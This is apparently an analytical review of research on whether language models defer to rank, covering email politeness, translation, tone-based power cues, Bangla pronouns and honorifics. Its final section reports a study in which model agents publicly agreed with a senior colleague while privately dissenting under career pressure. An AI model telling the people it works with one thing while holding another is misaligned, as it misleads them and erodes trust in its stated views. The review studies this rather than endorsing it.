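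Some models may also be bad at writing bluntly. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen 3 30B, a fairly small model, to rewrite emails so that they would score 1 out of 7 for both empathy and formality. It failed until they showed it examples of curt emails written by people. If a model's supposedly plain disagreement is still softened, the reason may be a lack of practice at writing plainly rather than regard for the boss.

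### Counting the softness of an email

Sakai and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write emails to a boss in nine workplace scenarios, with no instruction about harmony or face. The employee asks a favour in three scenarios, disagrees in three and refuses a task in three. For each scenario, each model wrote one email from an English prompt and one from a Japanese prompt, for a total of 54 drafts.

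To measure how soft the drafts were, Sakai and colleagues counted markers, which are words and phrases that make a message less direct or an imposition lighter. Markers of indirectness include hedges, rhetorical questions and sentences that avoid naming who is to blame. Markers of the second kind include apologies, thanks, polite request forms and offers of an easy way to refuse. The score is a rate:

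score = 100 × number of markers ÷ number of words

This measure can make an email that explains more look blunter. For example, the invented request "I'm sorry to trouble you, but would it be possible to finish by phone?" has 14 words and two markers, an apology and a polite request form, so it scores 14.3 per 100 words. Adding "because people answer differently on the phone and on a screen" brings it to 25 words and cuts the score to 8, although the request is just as polite and now gives the boss a reason.

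| Model | English prompt | Japanese prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.57 | 8.08 | +1.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.02 | 11.47 | +3.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.65 | 11.89 | +3.24 |

Each score is an average over nine drafts. One point equals one marked phrase in a 100-word email, so the Japanese prompts added between 1.5 and 3.5 phrases to an email of that length. The model mattered about as much as the prompt language. Japanese prompts scored 2.73 points above English ones on average, and Claude scored 2.94 points above GPT-5.5.

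The researchers picked two drafts of a request for leave, both written by Gemini, so only the prompt language differed. In the draft prompted in English, the employee says that missing a friend's wedding "is truly not an option for me". In the draft prompted in Japanese, the employee writes "I humbly ask for your permission" and apologises for "this selfish request".

Some of the difference seen with the Japanese prompt may come from convention rather than greater attention to hierarchy. The researchers translated the Japanese drafts into English before counting the markers. One of Claude's begins "Thank you for your hard work", which looks like a literal version of *otsukaresama desu*, an everyday greeting between Japanese colleagues, and ends "Thank you very much". Both are expressions of gratitude by the definitions in the marker list, and together they add about two points in an email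 of that length. A model could produce both by knowing how Japanese emails begin and end, without considering who will read them.

Sakai and colleagues took some of their markers from earlier research and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to suggest others, keeping only those that two of the researchers agreed on. Claude then had the highest scores, possibly because the list catches Claude's habits better than GPT-5.5's.

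### The two disagreement drafts

For the dispute about data collection, Claude wrote the softest draft when prompted in Japanese, and GPT-5.5 wrote the bluntest when prompted in English. Both drafts are about a hundred words long, not counting greetings and signatures.

| Part of the email | GPT-5.5, English prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Japanese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Thanks the boss for asking for contact by email | "Thank you for your hard work" |
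| Announcement | "I wanted to flag a concern" | "I am writing to share a concern" |
| Problem | Changing now "will introduce inconsistencies between datasets" | A change "may make it difficult to maintain consistency" |
| Consequence | A greater likelihood that the analysis "will be unreliable" | "I feel there is a risk" that it will be less reliable |
| Remedy | "I recommend" keeping the current method or testing the new one alongside it | "would it be possible to reconsider the timing and procedure of the change?" |
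| Close | Offers to assess the impact and asks whether to go ahead | Thanks the boss again |

The warning survives the softening, although in Claude's version "will" becomes "may" and the risk becomes something the writer feels.

The employee requests less in Claude's draft than in GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 has the employee recommend keeping the current method, or at least not relying on the new one alone. In Claude's draft, the employee asks the boss to reconsider only the "timing and procedure" of the change, which assumes the change will happen. The boss could grant that request by switching a week later, and the two halves of the data still would not be comparable. A marker count cannot detect this difference, because "would it be possible" counts as one polite request form whatever the employee requests.

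Neither draft contains the words "I disagree". Both models were asked for an email "expressing your concern about this direction", and both wrote about a concern, so some of the mildness may come from the prompt. Even the blunter draft is not very blunt. The marker list gives "I wanted to flag this before proceeding" as an example of disagreeing without admitting it, and GPT-5.5's email opens its case in almost the same words.

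These two drafts also differ more than drafts usually do, because for each type of email Sakai and colleagues chose the scenario with the widest gap between its highest and lowest scores, and used the drafts with those scores. This suited their aim of testing how strongly a draft can influence a writer. But the two drafts differ in both model and prompt language, so we can't tell from them which one made Claude's email softer.

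### Polite wording and tact

A message can be full of apologies and still embarrass its recipient. Suppose the employee says in front of the client, "I'm terribly sorry to raise this, but might it perhaps be worth checking whether the two halves compare at all?" The sentence would earn a high score, but the client would learn that the boss may have overlooked something basic.

Nguyen and colleagues tried to measure this separately. They built a game in which the player, as a human resources officer, writes emails to solve problems at a fictional company, and collected more than 600 emails by people and models. Besides empathy and formality, they scored tact, meaning whether an email handles the situation without saying more than it should. One task is to refuse a new engineer a private office. The researchers considered it tactless for even a friendly email to point out that he already earns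 more than in his last job, since this implies that he should be grateful and stop asking.

When other models judged the emails, the weaker judges preferred emails that used this argument and the stronger judges preferred emails that avoided it. Tact scores separated the two groups of judges better than politeness scores did. So tact and politeness differ in practice, and counting polite phrases is a poor substitute for judging tact. The tact scores came from a model, Gemini 3 Flash. Two other models gave similar scores, but models might share preferences that people do not.

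For a disagreement with a boss, a tact score would also have to cover timing and channel, which a marker count ignores.

### What employees did with the drafts

Sakai and colleagues generated the drafts for an experiment in which 86 Japanese and 89 American full-time employees each wrote three emails, in their own language, to an imagined boss. The employees wrote the first without help. For the other two, they could click a button to see a ready-made draft, blunt for one email and soft for the other, and edit it as they liked.

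In the unaided emails the Japanese participants used more markers than the Americans, chiefly polite request forms, apologies and intensifiers such as "sincerely". The drafts then pulled people in both directions. Compared with a participant's own first email, the score rose by 2.60 on average with a soft draft and fell by 2.09 with a blunt one. The averages hide a large difference between the groups:

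| Group | Change with the soft draft | Change with the blunt draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | +0.23 | −3.70 |
| Americans | +4.90 | −0.53 |

The researchers conclude that a draft has more influence when it clashes with the writer's own norms. A simpler explanation is that people mostly sent the draft. Between 87% and 95% of the words in the average final email came from it. Suppose a soft draft scores 12 and everyone sends it almost untouched. An American whose own email would have scored 7 moves up by 5 points, while a Japanese colleague who would have scored 11.5 moves up by half a point. The American's score changes more because it started further from the draft's, even if the clash does not make the draft more persuasive.

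The statistical model fits this reading. For every extra point a person's unaided email scored, the change that followed was 0.93 points lower. The figure would be exactly 1 if everybody had ended up with the same score regardless of their own style. Chance variation in the unaided email also pushes the figure towards 1, so it does not prove that people's own styles vanished, but little of them seems to have remained.

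One American who wrote unaided told the boss "I think we need to stick to our basics and revert changes". Another, who had the soft draft, thanked the boss for his hard work and asked whether it would be possible to reconsider. Forty per cent of the Americans said the two drafts felt equally natural, and only 30% preferred the blunt one. Among the Japanese participants, 49% preferred the soft draft and 19% the blunt one.

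The figures cover only participants who chose to look at both drafts. Nearly all the Japanese participants did (97%), but only 64% of the Americans did, and some of the rest said they wanted to write in their own words or did not trust AI with delicate matters. The American figures therefore describe the more willing users. Nobody sent an email to a boss. One bilingual coder counted all the markers, using English translations of the Japanese emails and checking them against the originals. Participants always wrote the unaided email first, but practice or fatigue are unlikely to explain changes in opposite directions.

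The result also matters for comparing models with people. Work emails may already contain a good deal of model-written politeness, so a human baseline has to come from people writing without a model's help.

### Translating a subordinate's email

*Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* does vary the instruction, but the model translates emails instead of composing them. American employees of a large technology company wrote five emails from a subordinate to a supervisor, including one that objects to an unrealistic timeline. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, translated each email into Japanese with three different prompts. The plain prompt only asked for a translation. The audience-targeted prompt told the model it was an experienced translator, specified that a subordinate in the US was writing to a Japanese supervisor, and asked for a polite, respectful tone. The instructional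 prompt added a paragraph on Japanese business etiquette.

A native speaker of Japanese then coded every email by hand. The table gives some of the counts across the five emails.

| Feature | English originals | Plain prompt | Audience-targeted prompt | Instructional prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Surnames | 0 | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| Job titles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Intensifiers | 6 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
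| Self-deprecation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Taking agreement for granted | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The audience-targeted prompt made the model switch from first names to surnames, although the prompt did not mention names. GPT-4.5 must have supplied that convention from its training. Job titles appeared only with the instructional prompt, which explains that people address superiors by surname and title. (The first names that came back with this prompt were in the signatures, where it called for the sender's full name.)

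The emails' directness hardly changed. The instructional prompt describes Japanese communication as "frequently indirect to maintain interpersonal harmony" and adds that people avoid direct refusals, which is close to a harmony instruction, but the coders found no steady movement from open statements towards hints. They had only about half a dozen such statements per version, so they could have missed a modest shift. A translator is also supposed to preserve what the original says, whereas a model that writes the email itself has more room to hide the objection, as Claude did with its request about "timing and procedure".

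In one case the politeness changed the content. The English request for a deadline extension explains that a dashboard is out of date and that the colleague responsible has promised to update it. The translation from the instructional prompt adds a phrase meaning "my failure to check properly". An American who could not read Japanese would have unknowingly admitted fault to his boss.

Fifty native Japanese speakers rated all fifteen translations from 1 to 7 without seeing the English. The plain versions averaged 5.52 for appropriateness, the audience-targeted ones 5.72 and the instructional ones 5.83. Both longer prompts scored statistically significantly higher than the plain one, but the difference between them was not significant. The averages for willingness to do what the email asked were 5.41, 5.55 and 5.64, and only the gap between the plain and instructional prompts was significant.

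These are small gains for such visible changes. Readers were already fairly content with plain translations that called the supervisor by his first name. Because they had no original to compare, their ratings don't measure whether the translations preserved the employee's message.

Responses to the instructional prompt are also weak evidence of what the model knows about rank, because the prompt tells it that Japan is "high-context, high power-distance, and collectivist", and that people of lower status show deference and apologise more to superiors. The model could apologise more just by following this description. The audience-targeted prompt tells the model less, but it introduces the supervisor's rank and nationality together. Japanese colleagues of equal rank also call each other by their surnames in business emails, so the switch to surnames could be a response to nationality rather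 than rank. A version addressed to a Japanese subordinate would have separated the two.

### Softness towards people who are not the boss

These models pass the test if "internalise" means only that a model can follow an instruction about rank. When a prompt specified a subordinate, a supervisor and a request for respect, GPT-4.5 produced suitable forms of address and apologies, and Japanese readers approved of them. In the email study, the models used soft wording with a boss without being asked to show respect. But neither study compares these messages with ones written to a trainee, so the softness may not be a response to rank.

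The emails in the human resources game lend some support to that suspicion. The writer addresses employees, not a superior, but the models' emails were still mostly formal and empathetic, while people's varied much more. The game's instructions partly explain this tone, since the task about the private office is to write "a warm, professional email".

Yet models are usually direct when they refuse requests from their own users. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that about 90% of these refusals were explicit, that none of the models hedged, and that on average only 3% of refusals gave an explanation before the "no". When prompted in Japanese to refuse a project on an employee's behalf, Claude apologised sincerely, wrote "I find it difficult to take this on at this time" and asked whether the boss would consider someone else. A refusal can therefore be blunt or gentle depending on whom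 the model is speaking for and what it is refusing. Rank might be part of the reason, but so might training, since companies have reason to make a chatbot refuse some requests firmly but not to make it do the same when writing as an imaginary employee.

Minimal pairs that change only the recipient's rank could separate these explanations. In *Evaluating Social Intelligence in LLMs via Japanese Honorifics in Email Generation*, Liu, Ishigaki and colleagues built a set of annotated Japanese emails covering six social-status relationships. Researchers can use this kind of material to check whether a model's honorifics follow the recipient's position.

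## Whether models notice rank without being told

In one sense, a model has internalised hierarchy if it can be told who outranks whom and work out for itself how the speaker should act. A harder test also leaves out the ranks, so the model has to infer them from how someone writes. People do this all the time. For example, few would guess that an intern sent the message "Figures by noon."

### Power in the tone of a message

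Tian, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Place*, built a test of the harder kind in Chinese. They started with 500 neutral questions and complaints about technology, work, everyday emergencies and general knowledge. A language model rewrote each one in eight voices, one for every combination of high or low power, strong or weak emotion, and expert or novice knowledge. The researchers kept a rewrite only if a second model correctly guessed all three settings from the wording alone. Human annotators then removed any that seemed implausible. The dataset, C-ISA (Chinese Implicit Style Accommodation), has 4,000 prompts.

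One of the neutral complaints is about a livestream purchase that does not match its description. In the "humble student" version, the user apologises for the intrusion, calls himself dull and asks how to handle it. In the "arrogant boss" version, he demands a solution and a reply within 30 minutes. Both users are calm and neither is an expert, so the two versions are designed to differ only in power.

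GPT-4o and five Chinese models answered every prompt twice. The first time they saw only the user's message. The second time they also had a system prompt, a set of instructions that a model receives before the user's message, which named the user's social identity and a suitable strategy for replying. An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Pro, scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it suited the user. The researchers then calculated a gap for each model and voice:

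gap = score with the system prompt − score without it

When answering the "angry boss", GLM-4.6 averaged 4.46 with the system prompt and 1.72 without it, a gap of 2.74. Tian and colleagues interpret a large gap as a sign that a model has the social skill but does not use it unless asked. They call this "social agnosia" and stress that the term describes the model's behaviour, not anything inside it.

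### Long answers to an angry boss

Every model had a positive gap for every voice, although the smallest was only 0.01. The gap was widest for the angry boss, who insults the model and blames it for whatever has gone wrong. Depending on the model, answers to him averaged 191 to 437 tokens (pieces of text about the size of a word) without the system prompt and 38 to 66 with it.

Tian and colleagues call the long answers "defensive submission". In their view, the model tries to avoid blame by explaining and denying, and a powerful, impatient person hears this as evasion. They treat the density of negations, words such as "not", as a sign of resistance. The length of the answers fits this account, but the negations fit it poorly. With the system prompt, the density of negations fell in three models and rose in the other three. Without it, all six models used negations more densely with a panicking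 novice than with the angry boss, possibly because they wrote things like "don't worry".

A long answer to this user may also simply be a failure to follow an explicit request. In the paper's illustration, a user asks about the biological clock and adds "Cut the crap! Point only!", and the model responds with a textbook definition. That answer would be just as bad if a trainee had asked for only the point, so the example is weak evidence that the model overlooked the user's power.

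### What the gap measures

The system prompt gives the model a strategy as well as a relationship. In the same illustration, it instructs the model to "Be Submissive & Concise" with the angry user. A model that writes something short and submissive has followed an instruction about rank, which is the weakest sense of "internalise". The experiment lacks a condition in which the system prompt contains only "this user is your boss". If scores rose as much as before, the models could already treat a boss appropriately and had only failed to recognise one, but if scores stayed low, the models needed the strategy. Barkett's pilot comes closer to this condition, and in it credentials alone made little difference to which copy of a model gave way.

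The judge's scoring rules add to the problem. To score well with the angry boss, a model must apologise unconditionally, avoid justifying itself and use as few words as possible, and the judge deducts marks for any explanation of the cause. Suppose the boss in the survey case shouts at the employee to send out the online form. An employee who answers that the two halves won't be comparable would score badly, while one who apologises and sends it would score well. The rules therefore measure giving way and give no credit for skilful disagreement. The system prompt also tells the model to do roughly what the judge rewards, so some increase was almost certain.

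The rules are nearly the reverse for other powerful users, so even within C-ISA there is no single right way to respond to power. A good answer to the "angry director" defends the work with data and does not grovel, and the judge deducts marks for excessive apology. A good answer to the "interviewer" is cold and confident.

### Whether power is the blind spot

Tian and colleagues conclude that the models fail most with powerful users, especially the angry boss and the arrogant boss. The table below shows averages over the six models for their scores and for the length of the answers they wrote without a system prompt. Each pair of voices differs only in power.

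| Voice | Power | Score without system prompt | Score with it | Gap | Length without it (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panicking novice | Low | 3.34 | 4.69 | 1.35 | 420 |
| Angry boss | High | 1.75 | 4.26 | 2.51 | 305 |
| Humble student | Low | 3.11 | 4.67 | 1.56 | 482 |
| Arrogant boss | High | 3.53 | 4.79 | 1.26 | 133 |
| Desperate expert | Low | 2.20 | 4.45 | 2.25 | 625 |
| Angry director | High | 3.32 | 3.86 | 0.54 | 500 |
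| Academic peer | Low | 3.64 | 4.86 | 1.22 | 480 |
| Interviewer | High | 2.89 | 3.58 | 0.69 | 619 |

The average gap is 1.25 for the four powerful voices and 1.60 for the four others, whereas the conclusion requires the powerful voices to have the larger gap. The arrogant boss has the fifth-largest gap of the eight, and the angry director has the smallest. The desperate expert, who has little power, has the second-largest. The models' gaps were larger with emotional users than with calm ones (1.66 against 1.18) and with novices than with experts (1.67 against 1.18), so either of those settings would be a better candidate for the blind spot than power.

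A small gap between unaided and aided scores does not always mean that a model did well, so the unaided scores matter too. Kimi-K2 scored 4.70 with the angry director unaided and 5.00 with help, so it had almost no room to improve. GPT-4o scored 2.23 and 2.44, so it answered him badly both times. Unaided scores average 2.87 for powerful users and 3.07 for the others, a small difference in the direction that Tian and colleagues expect. But this difference comes entirely from the angry director, without whom the powerful users average 3.25.

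The angry boss is really a client. His Chinese label is *baozao jiafang*, an irritable client, and *jiafang* is the usual word for the paying party in a contract. The scoring rules fit this meaning, since the judge has to look for refunds and compensation. An insulting customer has power over the person serving him, but apologising to him is more about customer service than workplace hierarchy. The two workplace superiors are the arrogant boss, who produced a middling gap, and the angry director, who produced the smallest.

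A more basic problem is that tone is an unreliable sign of rank. When checking the prompts, the second model had to label a message as high in power if it gave orders or asked pointed questions without any politeness markers, and as low in power if it contained pleas, honorifics or self-deprecation. This rule would rate a rude trainee as more powerful than a courteous chief executive. A model that did not treat a brusque stranger as its superior could therefore be right. To separate the effects of rank and tone, a researcher would have to state each speaker's rank and vary the tone independently, so that the prompts included polite bosses and rude trainees.

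### What the models adjusted unasked

Answer lengths in the table vary much more than Tian and colleagues suggest when they argue that models give everyone answers of similar length by default. Without a system prompt, the average answer was 133 tokens for the arrogant boss and 482 for the humble student. All six models wrote less to the arrogant boss than to the humble student, less to the angry boss than to the panicking novice, and less to the angry director than to the desperate expert, although for one model the last difference was a single token. All six also wrote more to the interviewer than to the academic peer.

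The wording of the messages explains this more simply than spontaneous sensitivity to power does. The model that wrote the arrogant boss's lines was told to use phrases such as "no explanations" and "results only", while the interviewer asks the model to explain underlying principles. Each group of answers has the length that the user requested. C-ISA therefore shows that models respond to the wording of a message, sometimes too weakly. It cannot show whether they notice rank, because the users differ in their requests as well as their apparent rank.

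The researchers repeated the test with two models trained mainly on English to check whether the pattern was specific to Chinese models. Grok-4 also had its largest gap with the angry boss (3.00) and a much smaller one with the arrogant boss (1.00). Llama-3.1-70B's scores are hard to interpret because some of its averages are as low as 0.14 on a scale that starts at 1. The researchers may have counted failed answers as zeros.

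### People and models in the same scenes

C-ISA has no human answers, so it can't show how an experienced employee would have scored. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* does include people. Its scenes resemble the one about the cake, but the speaker gives an opinion of a performance, such as a presentation or a concert, and privately rates it from zero to three hearts.

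In the multiple-choice version, the best open model, like people, preferred "wasn't terrible" to "was bad" when the speaker wanted to be both honest and kind about a performance that deserved no hearts. Across all the scenes, GPT-4o's choices had a rank correlation of 0.75 with people's, compared with 0.11 for the small Llama-3.1-8B. Size alone did not explain the results, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached only 0.41. People spread their choices over several answers, while a model usually repeated the same one, even when the researchers gave it a different persona each time.

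The researchers then asked 156 people and three of the larger models to write their own replies, and sorted the wording into Brown and Levinson's strategies. When performances were bad, both people and models used a lot of negative politeness, such as hedges and apologies. As performances got better, both paid more compliments. People also used less negative politeness, but the models kept hedging, even when they had an excellent performance to report and their only goal was to be informative.

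In the formula W = D + P + R, praise should lower R because it hardly threatens anyone's face, but the models' wording did not become more direct when the threat was lower. A model that hedges when it tells someone that a presentation was good may also hedge in the survey email out of habit, whoever receives it.

The habit also makes hedges less informative. The researchers give the example of "your analysis seems reasonably sound", which may point to weaknesses or may just be how the system expresses approval. A boss who receives cautious wording in every email could easily skim past the one caution that mattered, "this may make the halves harder to compare".

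Readers did not seem to mind the hedging. Another 156 people compared replies in pairs and preferred the models' to the human ones 66% of the time. The models' replies also suited their stated goals better. Given one reply written for the right goal and one written for a different goal, readers chose the right one 25 percentage points more often than chance when models wrote the replies, and 16 points more often when people did. However, the preferred replies did not differ significantly from the others in their politeness strategies (p = 0.087), so the result does not show that readers liked the hedging. The readers were also judging replies addressed to someone else, and a person whose own presentation got the lukewarm "reasonably sound" might have been less pleased.

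None of this tests rank directly. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, the person giving an opinion "knows a lot about" the activity. The persona version adds details such as whether he is a critic, teacher, friend or colleague, but the researchers found that these had no real effect on how closely models matched people. However, no scene says that one person is the other's superior, and the occupations vary along with the speaker's race, gender, city and experience. So this result is only a hint that models may ignore social roles that a prompt mentions in passing.

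The comparison also depends on what counts as a hedge. Two language models labelled the strategies, and the researchers then checked and corrected the labels. The checking was important because models are weak at this kind of judgement. In *T-FIX* (2025), experts reviewed a model's ratings of claims about politeness. They agreed with it about explicit cues such as "please" and "thank you", but found that it too readily treated "I think", "maybe" and "could you" as signs of politeness. The same weakness may affect the scores in C-ISA, where an LLM judge assessed tone in thousands of answers.

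### Vague answers and blunt ones

*When Do LLMs Say “Some”?* qualifies the view that models are uniformly over-polite by testing a very small hedge, the word "some". If every student in a class dislikes a flower basket, "some of them dislike it" is literally true, but most listeners will take it to mean that others like it. A speaker can therefore use "some" to spare the feelings of the person who made the basket.

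Mandarin speakers and three models completed sentences like this one and also judged whether answers they were given were acceptable. When the true answer was "all" and would have embarrassed the listener, people used "some" in 47% of their answers, compared with 3% in neutral scenes. The models showed a similar pattern, using "some" in 47% to 96% of their answers in the embarrassing scenes and never in the neutral ones. DeepSeek-R1, the model trained to reason at length before answering, came closest to people's mix of answers.

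People and models differed more in their judgements. People accepted the blunt answer "all" in only 11% of the embarrassing scenes, while the models accepted it in 52% to 77%. These models often wrote the gentle answer themselves but also often accepted the blunt one. If they behaved the same way with a boss, a polite email would indicate how they tend to write but would be only weak evidence that they apply the same norm to others. That matters for the strongest sense of "internalise", in which a model expects other people to defer as well. But some of the difference may come from the question. A model asked whether a true statement is "acceptable" could answer yes just because the statement is true.

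The study's embarrassing scenes mention the motive, for example that the speaker does not want her friend to feel embarrassed or that the listener is very sensitive, so the models did not have to notice the threat to face by themselves. The study also did not vary rank.

### When the right word is informal

An English speaker can be polite to everyone without saying anything clearly wrong. That is harder in Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh, which has three words for "you". *Apni* is respectful and is used for elders, people in authority and strangers, so a mother who calls her small son *apni* has made a mistake. *Tumi* is for peers, or for speaking kindly to someone junior. *Tui* is for close friends, siblings and children.

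In *BANGLASOCIALBENCH*, Sijan, Rifat and colleagues (2026) used this to test twelve models. Native speakers wrote 590 short scenes that state who is speaking to whom, where and why, and the models had to choose the pronoun the speaker would conventionally use. In one scene, an elderly deputy director angrily informs a middle-aged assistant director about new rules for checking passports. Annotators marked one pronoun as the best answer and, in 157 scenes, a second as acceptable. The scenes do not recommend deference or any other strategy, so they come closer than C-ISA to testing the second sense of "internalise".

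Most of the models chose a pronoun that was too polite far more often than one that was too familiar, and some, including DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemma 3 12B, often defaulted to *apni*. The mistakes were concentrated in informal settings and in scenes where an older person speaks to a younger one. The models did better when a younger person addressed an elder.

A test that contained only the second kind of scene would have missed this problem, because a model that always says *apni* would pass it. The same can happen in a mixed test if most scenes call for respect. Suppose that 80 scenes out of 100 require *apni*, because the listener is senior, and the other 20 require something more familiar. Here are three imaginary models:

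| Model | Says *apni* to seniors | Says *apni* to juniors | Total correct | Difference between seniors and juniors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always polite | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0 points |
| Notices rank but leans towards politeness | 95% | 60% | 84% | 35 points |
| Notices rank, with some errors both ways | 85% | 15% | 85% | 70 points |

The total scores are almost the same, although the first model ignores rank and the third responds to it strongly. The last column shows this difference. It also shows that a model can be too polite and still respond to rank. The second model makes most of its mistakes with juniors, as the real models did, yet it still treats juniors and seniors differently. The errors in Bangla therefore show that the models lean towards politeness, but do not show that they ignore hierarchy.

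The lean toward the formal *apni* could be sensible. Calling a child *apni* sounds odd, but calling a senior official *tui* is an insult, so *apni* is the safer choice for an uncertain speaker. Many foreigners learning the language probably make the same choice. Sijan and colleagues suggest that the models' training data is a more likely cause, since much of the Bangla available in bulk is formal.

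One of their results counts against deliberate caution. For six models, they could read the probability given to each pronoun. A cautious speaker should be less sure when two pronouns are acceptable, but in five of the six models the favourite's median probability in those scenes was 1.00, the same as in scenes with one right answer. These models were not weighing *apni* against *tumi* and narrowly choosing the safer one. Still, the probability of a multiple-choice letter is a rough measure of a model's certainty about a social norm, and a model could have learned the cautious choice so well in training that it gives the other pronoun almost no probability.

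The scenes also mix age with other kinds of rank. Their labels record who is older, and in the printed office examples the older person also holds the higher post, so a model could get the deputy director's scene right from her age alone. Age and social position conflict in the paper's scene of a teenage boy telling an old cobbler to clean his shoes. That scene would show which of the two matters, as would one in which a young manager speaks to an elderly clerk. Even the human annotators sometimes disagreed about the best pronoun, most often in everyday social scenes.

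Choosing the right pronoun is also easier in answer to a direct question than in the middle of an email, because the question makes it clear that the form of address matters. A model that answers correctly may still use the wrong pronoun when its task is to write an email about a survey.

English has no *tui*, but a researcher can build an equivalent into the survey case by adding a message for which soft wording is wrong. Suppose a trainee who works with the employee every day is about to send out the online form by mistake. The natural message is "Stop, don't send it yet". If the model apologises for interrupting and asks whether the trainee could possibly hold off, its equally careful email to the boss is not evidence that it noticed the boss's rank. If it tells the trainee to stop but softens its words to the boss, the urgency may explain the difference, so the test also needs a case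 in which the boss is about to send the form by mistake.

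## Public agreement, private dissent and giving way

Soft wording is only one of the things that can pass for deference. Suppose the boss reads the employee's reply and believes that he is happy with the online form. The employee may have objected so gently that the boss missed it. He may have agreed because the boss was listening, while still thinking that the switch is a mistake. Or he may have changed his mind. A private reply helps to tell these apart:

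| | Reply to the boss | Reply the boss will never see |
|---|---|---|
| Softened objection | "Might it be worth checking whether the two halves compare?" | "They won't compare. Stay on the phone." |
| Public agreement, private dissent | "The form makes sense. I'll set it up." | "They won't compare. Stay on the phone." |
| Change of position | "The form makes sense. I'll set it up." | "The form makes sense." |

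Someone who sees only the replies to the boss can't distinguish the last two rows. An off-the-record channel supplies the missing column.

### Two replies to a senior colleague

In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) gave models the junior role in three workplace disputes and collected their public and confidential statements. Two copies of the same model discuss a decision for five rounds, and the junior speaks first. In every round, each copy makes a confidential statement and a public one in separate calls, and fills in a questionnaire for each channel. Only the public statements enter the shared conversation. Every statement must begin with one of two labels, such as "promote" or "do not promote", and the channels diverge when their labels differ.

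The disputes are:

- An early-career academic and a senior co-author have to decide whether to submit a paper now or finish more experiments first. The senior wants to wait.
- A mid-level manager on a promotion committee has doubts about a candidate whom a senior leader is sponsoring.
- The policy director of an environmental group has doubts about a climate bill that the chair of its coalition wants to endorse.

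Each dispute has five versions. The baseline describes only the roles. In two versions, the junior is under pressure to agree, because of a past favour or because the senior will soon have a say over the junior's future. In the promotion dispute, for instance, the senior leader once rescued the manager's own promotion, or will soon help to judge whether the manager is ready for the next one. The other two versions give the junior extra reasons to keep to his own view, again based on the past or the future. Ten models each went through every version of every dispute five times, for a total of 750 runs.

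In the baseline, the junior's public and confidential labels differed in 2.8% of turns. This fell to 0.5% when he had extra reasons to keep to his own view and rose to 39.9% when the prompt pressed him to agree. The senior's two labels almost always matched.

The models varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest average of the ten, diverging in 9.3% of turns under each kind of pressure. Gemini 3.1 Pro diverged in 92.0% of turns after a past favour and 90.7% when its future was at stake. Some models responded very differently to the two kinds of pressure. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite diverged in 30.7% of turns after a favour and never when its future was at stake. Each of these rates comes from 75 turns in only 15 conversations, and a model that has taken a position in one round tends to keep it in the next, so gaps of a few points between models mean little.

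### Standing firm and giving way

The rate of divergence can be low either because the junior keeps its own view or because it adopts the senior's completely. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues also report how often the junior's label matched the senior's in each channel. The table combines those figures with the rates of divergence, counting turns out of 75 in the versions where the senior has a say over the junior's future.

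| Model | Disagreed in both channels | Agreed only in public | Agreed only off the record | Agreed in both channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 68 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48 | 7 | 0 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 53 | 2 | 14 | 6 |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each agreed both publicly and privately in exactly a third of their turns, as they would if they had been fully persuaded in one dispute out of three. In the remaining turns, Flash-Lite disagreed openly, while GPT-5.4 agreed in public and dissented in private. Claude's low divergence leaves out 20 turns in which it sided with the senior both publicly and privately. DeepSeek mostly diverged in the unexpected direction, opposing the senior in public and agreeing in private. In one confidential reply about the paper, it cited the senior's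 influence over tenure and wrote that "my actual view is to delay".

Across all ten models and both kinds of pressure, the junior most often disagreed both in public and in private (47% of turns). It agreed in public but disagreed in private in 35% of turns, agreed in both in 13%, and disagreed in public but agreed in private in 5%.

The 13% looks like a real change of position, but the senior's arguments can't fully explain it. The senior argued for the same side in the baseline, where the junior agreed in public in fewer than 2% of turns. The added text contained no new evidence about the paper, the candidate or the bill, and mentioned only what the junior owed the senior or could lose.

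In one run of the promotion dispute, Flash-Lite, as the manager, first opposed the promotion both publicly and confidentially. In the second round it changed its public position to "promote" and kept it, but its confidential label remained opposed throughout. By the third round it was writing confidentially that it had agreed "to preserve internal cohesion".

A public "yes" can still include an objection. In one run of the climate dispute, DeepSeek endorsed the bill in every public statement and opposed it in every confidential one. But it told the chair in public that the endorsement must "explicitly condition our support" on efforts to make the bill enforceable. The statement is labelled as agreement, but the chair still learns what is wrong with the bill. In the survey case, the equivalent would be "yes to the form, provided we test first whether the two halves compare", which is closer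 to a softened objection than to silence.

### Seniority or the price of dissent

The scenario texts affect how to interpret the 40%, because the roles already differ in rank in the baseline: a senior co-author and an early-career one, a senior leader and a mid-level manager, a coalition chair and one of its members. With only that difference in the prompt, the junior disagreed openly in about 98% of turns.

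The role descriptions encouraged some of this frankness. In the prompts, the manager is "not fully convinced" by the candidate, and the policy director is inclined to delay endorsement. Only the early-career academic starts without a stated preference.

The pressure versions change what the junior owes or stands to lose. When the senior will chair the tenure committee or influence funding, the text gives the senior real power as well as a title. These versions arguably raise P, the hearer's power, in Brown and Levinson's formula. Their theory predicts more cautious wording in that case, but the models also reversed their answers. A past favour differs from power because people repay favours to equals and juniors too. In no version does someone of equal or lower rank do the favour or hold power over the junior's career, so the study cannot show whether rank adds anything to the effect of either.

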